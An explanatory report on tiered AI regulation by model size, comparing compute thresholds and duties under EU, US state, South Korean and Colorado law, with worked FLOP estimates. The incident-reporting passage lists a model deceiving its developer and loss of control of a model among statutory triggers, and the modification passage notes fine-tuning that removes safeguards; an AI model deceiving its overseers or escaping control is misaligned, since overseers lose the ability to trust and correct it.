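# Should AI rules scale with model size? Thresholds, small open models and liability

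## What does it mean to regulate AI models by size?

A uniform rule on artificial intelligence (AI) places the same duties on every model or developer, while a tiered rule adds duties as a model or its developer crosses set thresholds. Legislators have favoured thresholds based on size, usually measured by the amount of computing used to train the model. They reason that the largest models can do the most, and so could do the most harm. The European Union, California and New York all have laws with such thresholds. Some critics fear that rules written for the largest models will burden harmless small ones, and others fear that exemptions for small models will also cover dangerous ones.

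Suppose a law requires anyone who releases an AI model to commission an outside safety audit first. Two developers fall under it. One is a university group that wants to publish a small model for anyone to download. The other is a company training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. If the two audits cost about the same, the company will hardly notice the bill, while the university group may decide to keep its model to itself. The company's auditors might discover that its model can help someone break into a bank's computers. The university's auditors might spend the same weeks confirming that theirs can do nothing of the sort. (Whether it is safe to assume this in advance is one of the things in dispute.)

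Both developers have real counterparts. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built a family of models with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and gave it away. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta, which built Llama 3.1 405B, is a counterpart to the company. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes that model as comparable to GPT-4, then among the leading models.

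### Two ways to measure size

When people call a model small, they usually mean that it has few parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Most of the laws instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Training compute excludes the computing that runs the finished model for its users, which can grow far larger than training compute if the model is popular.

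For an ordinary language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

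Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the figures for the smaller Apertus model:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

And Meta's, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result matches Meta's published figure and is about 53 times the first. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters.

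Three lines matter in current law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings some basic duties. Above 10^25 the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and heavier duties follow. California and New York both start at 10^26, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports. Against those lines, and using the formula throughout, four models come out like this:

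| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^23, 10^25 |

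The choice of threshold determines which of the two developers the audit law covers. If it starts at 10^25 FLOP, the law covers the company but not the university. At 10^26 it covers neither. At 10^23 it covers both, so a tiered rule treats them the same way a uniform rule would. The largest models now use far more compute than Meta's did. Our World in Data's highest current estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

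GPT-3 is in the table because it shows how much the two measures of size, parameters and training compute, can differ. It has 22 times as many parameters as the small Apertus model, but OpenAI trained it on so much less text that the training took less than half the compute. (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, almost exactly what the formula gives.) President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined one class of models partly as having "at least tens of billions of parameters". GPT-3 meets that criterion, but the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model doesn't, even though it was trained with more than twice as much compute.

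The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of theirs each time, and the usual practice is to count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does. The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of its worked examples, a language model with about 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of chip time comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the 8-billion-parameter model above. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent with either method.

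People also disagree about which operations belong in the total. Published estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU's test for systemic risk also counts later training and the computing used to generate any private machine-written training data. About half of the 1,102 notable models in the database that Our World in Data draws on have no public compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) argues that companies already track this figure and should have to publish it.

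### Open weights and fine-tuning

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Hernández-Cano and colleagues distinguish these models from "fully open" ones such as Apertus, whose makers also release the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. For most regulatory purposes, the release of the weights matters more than the release of code or data, because once the weights are public, the developer can neither monitor how people use the model nor take it back.

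Small and open are separate properties, though writers often treat them as one. Meta, for example, released the weights of its 405-billion-parameter model. But the two do tend to go together. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, with data running to 2024, found downloadable weights for almost half of the models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and most of those used between 10^23 and 10^24.

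Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. By the formula, someone who downloads the 8-billion-parameter model and trains it on another billion tokens, say of legal or medical text, uses about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, one part in 15,000 of what the university used. If every fine-tuned copy counted as a new model under the audit law, everyone who made one would need an audit, but if none did, nobody would have to examine the changed versions. In the EU, a modifier takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original model's compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the small Apertus model that would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 5,000 times the compute of the fine-tune in the example.

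### Size, capability, risk and wealth

A legislator who exempts "small models" may have any of four properties in mind, including size, capability (what a model can actually do) and training compute. Size and capability are related, but a bigger model isn't always more capable. Within one family of Meta models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, rose with size. Meta reported 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3 for its models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But the 70-billion-parameter model also scored slightly higher than Nvidia's Nemotron 4, which has 340 billion parameters and scored 82.6. Capability doesn't depend only on compute either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier forward, as the Chinese technology site IT之家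 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The largest Claude models could have used more, but by his account some of the year's leading models used roughly a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, or less.

Risk depends on which abilities a model has and who can get access to them. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and can only play chess. It falls outside the rules, even though it took more compute to train than the small Apertus model. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, because its drafters worried about what such models might help someone make. A rule based on compute can go wrong at either of two steps, because it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for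 risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes.

The fourth property is the developer's wealth, which determines who can afford to comply. Supporters of compute thresholds say the thresholds spare small firms and universities, since frontier training costs so much. This is broadly right, but compute is only a loose guide to wealth. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, also makes an 8-billion-parameter model, which by *UberWeb*'s count took the same 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP as the Swiss one. The Swiss group had up to 4,096 processors on a public supercomputer, and its larger model reached nearly two-thirds of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. A university that used twice as much compute as that model took would have the same duties as a frontier company.

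### What sets off a duty, and when

Legislators can attach duties to the model, to the developer or to the use. A model-based rule can set a threshold for compute or for capability, meaning tested ability at something such as cyberattack. An entity-based rule depends on features of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole model families, rather than single models, when a company produces dozens of near-identical variants of one model. Rules can also combine these triggers. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers that have both a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

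A use-based rule applies according to what an AI system is for, such as hiring or medical decisions, whatever the size or money involved. If a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on the university's small model, the rule covers it just as it would a tool built on Meta's. Much of the EU's AI Act works this way, though it also has compute thresholds. The duty falls mainly on whoever builds or runs the tool, which suits the university group because it can't know what strangers do with a model they download. Use-based rules help less against someone who uses a model to write malicious software at home, since that person won't report what they are using it for.

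The law can act before release or after harm. The audit is a duty before release, and for this purpose compute has an advantage over capability. A developer can work out the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, and so know whether the model will exceed the threshold. Capability can't be tested until there is a model, so the tests can delay a release but come too late to govern the training itself.

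After a model causes harm, the main legal instrument is liability, under which a court orders the developer to pay, either because it failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or whether or not it did (strict liability). Liability applies to models of every size unless a legislature writes in a threshold, but its effects vary because damages depend on the harm, and a model that hurts nobody should produce none. The developers of a harmless model can still fear a lawsuit, and a university group without a legal department may feel that fear more than Meta does. Size could also affect liability without a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts might treat a model's training compute as evidence that its developer could have foreseen the harm.

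### The two errors

Any rule can be what lawyers call over-inclusive, burdening models that would have done no harm, or under-inclusive, missing models that do harm. When a rule relies on a single threshold on a single measure, moving the threshold to reduce one error tends to increase the other. The Commission first proposed to treat models as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). It then raised the threshold to 10^23, explaining that the models below that figure in its sample were research models from academic and non-profit groups. Anthropic, by contrast, has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold for frontier models be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 because, McCandlish said, the higher figure by itself may miss some highly capable models.

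A law can ease this trade-off by using its threshold as a first filter. In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced ones. Both corrections take staff and evidence, and the first requires the developer to make the case. How far a legislature should lean towards one error or the other depends on how often each occurs and how much harm it does. To decide, the legislature needs both a count of wasted audits like the university's and some estimate of the harm that unaudited small models could do.

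## Which laws already treat small and large models differently?

In July 2026 Illinois enacted something close to the audit law imagined above. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first US state law to require AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Swiss universities wouldn't need one, because the requirement applies only to developers that exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue, thresholds that California and New York also use. South Korea uses the same compute threshold but imposes different duties. The European Union's compute threshold is lower, and both the EU and Colorado have other rules that apply regardless of model size.

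### The EU's tiers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The model rules impose duties only on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, only as an indication, to identify general-purpose models among those that can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it handles a wide enough range of tasks, and a model above it that only plays chess does not count.

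The developer of a general-purpose model, which the Act calls a "provider", has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask for, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, so being based in Switzerland, outside the EU, doesn't exempt the Swiss group.

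Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rijo cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the threshold in June 2025.

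Compute only creates a presumption, because the legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses 10^25, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the top tier. The argument should get easier to make for a model of a given ability as the most advanced models improve. The highest estimate of training compute for any current model is about 94 times the EU's threshold, so a developer that barely crosses the threshold today might well be able to show that its model is far behind.

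The Commission can also move a model into the tier with the heaviest duties, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the factors it should weigh, including parameters, training data, compute, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a small but very popular model could in principle face the heaviest duties. Its provider could ask for a reassessment after six months. No US state gives its regulators a comparable power over smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of laws up to June 2026, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

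### Open and modified models in the EU

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies downstream if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Under the same conditions, a provider outside the EU doesn't need an EU representative. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, since publishing the weights doesn't reveal what the model was trained on.

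A provider loses this relief when its model has systemic risk, however open the release. It can also lose it through the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines a licence doesn't count as open-source if it forbids commercial use or makes companies above a certain number of users ask for separate permission. Charging for access to the model has the same effect. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission, so even the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fails the test, while Apertus, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, passes. (Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, as Llama 3.1 was, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.)

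A modifier who uses more than a third of the original model's compute becomes a provider, but its basic duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed and what data it added. Many developers keep their compute secret. In those cases, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

These thresholds are high. To become the provider of a modified Llama 3.1 405B, a developer would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute for all of the larger Apertus model's training. Someone who fine-tuned such a model to remove its safeguards would normally use a tiny fraction of that, and would take on no duties as a model provider.

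### Relief for smaller firms

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the two compute thresholds unchanged and did more for small companies than for small models. The original Act already had concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets. The amendment extends several of them to "small mid-cap" firms, which have fewer than 750 staff. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026). Its drafters worried that a growing company would face the rules for large enterprises all at once when it passed the limit.

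The concessions mainly concern "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on how a system is used. Both small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and mid-caps may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the bodies that certify products must accept. They may scale their quality-management system (the internal procedures that keep a product compliant) to the size of the organisation, though the European Union still requires the same rigour and level of protection. They also get priority access to the EU-level "sandbox", where firms can try out products under a regulator's supervision. SMEs, but not mid-caps, may also meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way that the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms.

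None of this changes the model tiers, so a start-up that trains a model past 10^25 FLOP still has the duties of the top tier. A public university may get no relief either, because the EU's definition of a small enterprise generally excludes those in which public bodies control 25 percent or more.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states had enacted laws on frontier models by October 2026, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some of its duties do not apply until 2028.

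All three apply the 10^26 threshold to models trained on broad data for general use. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains such a model, and a "large" frontier developer also exceeded the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts, so a small laboratory that belongs to a technology giant is classed as large.

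The California and New York definitions exclude people who modify other developers' models. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and fine-tuning someone else's giant model takes far less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the New York law as also excluding companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models. The EU sets its threshold for modifiers at a third of the original model's training compute, whereas the American threshold is a fixed amount.

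A well-funded start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP before it has much revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one. The table separates the start-up's legal duties from those that apply only to larger firms.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every frontier developer** | | | |
| Basic transparency report for each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
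| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Large frontier developers only** | | | |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Risk assessments summarised in the transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
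| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The start-up's short transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It doesn't have to include any safety tests. The start-up must publish the report by the time it releases the model, and again for any substantially modified version. If it redacts trade secrets or security details, it must explain why and keep the unredacted report for five years.

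Incident reports should be rare, because the statutes require them only for serious events. These are theft of or tampering with the weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. This is a limited version of marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the start-up has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

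In California, the start-up also may not stop employees who work on these risks from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so, and it must tell them their rights. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

If the start-up ignores the transparency report requirement, SB 53 provides no fine. Its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can seek it. But an employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue a frontier developer of any revenue, and a court can award attorney's fees, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. New York and Illinois also reserve their main penalties for large developers, and both rule out private lawsuits under their acts. A company between the two thresholds would therefore comply with most of these duties only out of goodwill, or because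 it expects its revenue to pass $500 million soon.

The revenue threshold was a late addition. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed setting it at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the legislature settled on $500 million. New York's original act defined a large developer by its spending instead, as one that spent more than $5 million in compute costs on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. A start-up with a lot of funding but little revenue could easily have met that test. Under the amended act it gets the lighter duties, even if its model is as capable as any on the market.

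In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law's definitions are still appropriate. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation.

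The state laws also treat universities differently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges in the state insofar as they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a public research consortium. SB 53 has no such exemption. On its wording, a rich private university that trained a model past 10^26 FLOP would count as a large frontier developer, just as a company would.

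For those large developers, New York and Illinois go beyond California. Both states make them file a statement naming their owners and contact people, and both charge them to cover the cost of running the scheme. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements, including those of the developer's own published framework. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit mainly tests whether the company did what it promised, unlike the test in the opening example, which was meant to check whether the university's model was dangerous.

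### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and consequential the system is. Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on what they have done. These duties have no revenue test, so the start-up in the earlier example couldn't count on its low revenue to lighten them. The ministry has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

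### Rules that ignore size

The same Korean act also places duties on businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, regardless of compute. This category includes systems used to decide on hiring or loans. The EU's high-risk category works in much the same way. It covers AI that companies use to filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or mark exams, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside this category, but not if it profiles people.

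The duties for high-risk systems are heavier than those for an ordinary general-purpose model. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and documentation, build in human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. Technical standards weren't ready, so the European Union postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

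Colorado's first attempt at a use-based law never took effect. The state passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the new start date. "It was pretty aggressive," Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader, said of the old law in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

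Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that make or "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It replaces the old act's rules on how companies governed their AI, which were meant to prevent discrimination, with disclosure and documentation requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law binds both developers and the businesses that use their tools, with some exceptions, and only the attorney general can enforce it. In employment, it covers decisions on hiring, promotion, pay and performance, according to Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026).

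Whether the duties reach a tool's developer depends on what the tool is for. The law firm Finnegan notes that the definition leaves out consumer chat tools that nobody has contracted or intended to use in consequential decisions. In a discrimination suit under the state's existing laws, the developer and the user are each liable for their own share of the fault. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that the developer isn't liable when the user put the tool to a purpose the developer had not intended, documented or advertised. The attorney general still has to define "materially influence" in rules due by the day the law takes effect.

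### One small model under each law

Suppose the university group offers its 8-billion-parameter model as a free download. A company with 20 staff fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of old job applications and sells the result as a tool that ranks applicants. Employers in Europe, Colorado and South Korea buy the tool.

| Law | Free download | Inside the hiring product |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | University: copyright policy and summary of training data | University: the same, and perhaps a written agreement with the company. Company: high-risk duties from December 2027 |
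| California, New York, Illinois | Nothing | Nothing |
| South Korea | No duties from the compute line | Company: high-impact duties |
| Colorado | Probably nothing | Company and employers: documentation and notices from January 2027 |

The answer under the American frontier laws is the same in both columns because those laws depend only on compute and revenue. At 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the model is about 139 times below their compute threshold. It is about seven times above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, which is why the university has any duties. If the group had chosen a licence that barred commercial use, it would also have to provide technical documentation, give information to downstream companies and appoint a representative in the EU.

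The company's fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold that would make it the provider of a new model. But it is the provider of a high-risk system. Because the company is small, it can use a simpler form and follow lighter procedures, but it must still meet the substantive requirements. Employers who buy the tool must tell applicants that they are using it.

The university's position in Europe is less clear. The European Union requires the maker of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model for it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the maker will get. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, as the university's is. It is hard to see how this would work when the supplier has never heard of the customer. If "supplies" covers an anonymous download, the university could need a written agreement with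 every company that builds a hiring tool on its model.

The university is safer in Colorado. It never offered its model for ranking job applicants, so it could argue that the company is the developer of the hiring tool and that the law doesn't cover its own model. That argument would be weaker if the download page advertised the model as good at screening CVs.

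## How well does training compute predict capability and risk?

The American frontier laws don't cover the university's 8-billion-parameter model because its training used too little compute. That makes sense only if compute is a guide to what a model can do. There is good evidence that, among models built with the methods of one period, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But a threshold written into a statute also depends on a fixed number, such as 10^26 FLOP, representing roughly the same level of ability from one year to the next, and the evidence is mostly against that.

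### Scaling laws

A model's "loss" measures how far wrong its predictions of the next token are in pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. (Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic with McCandlish.) For a developer who divides the compute well between parameters and text, the curve is roughly

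L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is loss and C is training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent. By this estimate, that is the gain to expect between a model at the EU's 10^25 threshold and one built the same way at the American 10^26.

Loss falls regularly enough with training compute that a developer can train several small models, fit a line through the results and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

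Nobody can tell from an 11 percent fall in loss whether a model has become able to write working malicious software, and researchers find scores on particular tests harder to forecast than loss. Still, ability does improve as loss falls over time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Likewise, test scores rose with size across Meta's three Llama 3.1 models.

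### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But they argue that regulators need a way to decide which models to examine, and that compute does this better than the alternatives.

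The advantages of using training compute are mostly practical. It is known before training begins and easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. It is also hard to cheat on, because a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, which is what the regulator wanted.

Compute also costs money, which keeps small developers, such as university groups, from crossing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by accident. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 A100s running for a year. In practice it would take more, because training never reaches a chip's full speed.

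Heim and Koessler propose that the developer of a model above the compute threshold notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results, rather than the compute, would then determine which safeguards the model needs. They accept that a law might require some safeguards based on compute alone, as a precaution, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

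A compute threshold also avoids unnecessary testing. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that a regulator who wants to judge every model by its actual dangers must have every model tested. That could mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, which start-ups would struggle to pay for. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can only be measured after release.

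Transformer's argument assumes that new and dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had similar abilities and, according to the article, similar training compute.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds the same year. In Heim and Koessler's summary, she doubted that compute tracks risk and warned that any threshold might soon be obsolete. They replied that she had misdescribed the existing laws, which mostly use compute to trigger scrutiny, and had overlooked how useful a rough filter can be. They answer her first point better than her second. A filter that picks out too many models wastes some effort, but later tests can correct the mistake. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, no later test takes place, so how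 quickly the threshold goes out of date matters a good deal.

### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training. This is algorithmic progress, and it means that any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a model that once took C₀ FLOP will take C₀ / r^t after t years. It falls below a threshold T after

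t = log(C₀ / T) / log(r)

The rate r is hard to estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on leading tests was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But that is the price of running models, and it reflects cheaper chips and competition as well as better methods. Running costs can even fall while training compute rises, because a developer can train a small model, which is cheap to run, on far more text than usual. The rate for training methods alone is probably lower, so the table includes an assumed factor of 3 alongside Thompson's range. It starts from the estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

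| Yearly improvement | Time to fall to 10^26 FLOP | Time to fall to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (assumed) | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, by late 2028 a developer could match GPT-6 Astra without crossing the American threshold. The training run would still be very large, and no hobbyist could pay for it. But the developer would have none of the duties that the American laws impose for frontier models.

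Companies use at least some of the savings to train larger models. Training compute for leading models grew about fourfold a year from 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, while the compute needed for any given ability fell. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, and the models below it also become more capable. Heim and Koessler expected these changes to be gradual enough for regulators to keep up. That depends on how quickly a legislature can act, since a threefold change each year compounds to 27-fold in three years.

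### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, such as its worked answers to hard problems. The smaller model therefore benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but the formula for the smaller model's training compute does not count that compute.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took Qwen2.5, a model of about 33 billion parameters from its competitor Alibaba, and trained it further on the output of its own larger model, R1. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and DeepSeek's version scored 62 percent. Some of that gain comes from the smaller model learning to reason at length before it answers, which takes more computing each time someone uses it.

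The extra training can be small. By the formula, training a model of that size on another 10 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But distillation requires someone to build the larger model first. A law that covers large models therefore still lets the regulator study most new abilities before they spread to small ones, though this helps only if the regulator acts on what it learns.

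### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers now train their models at length with reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Scaling laws like those from 2020 do not account for this stage.

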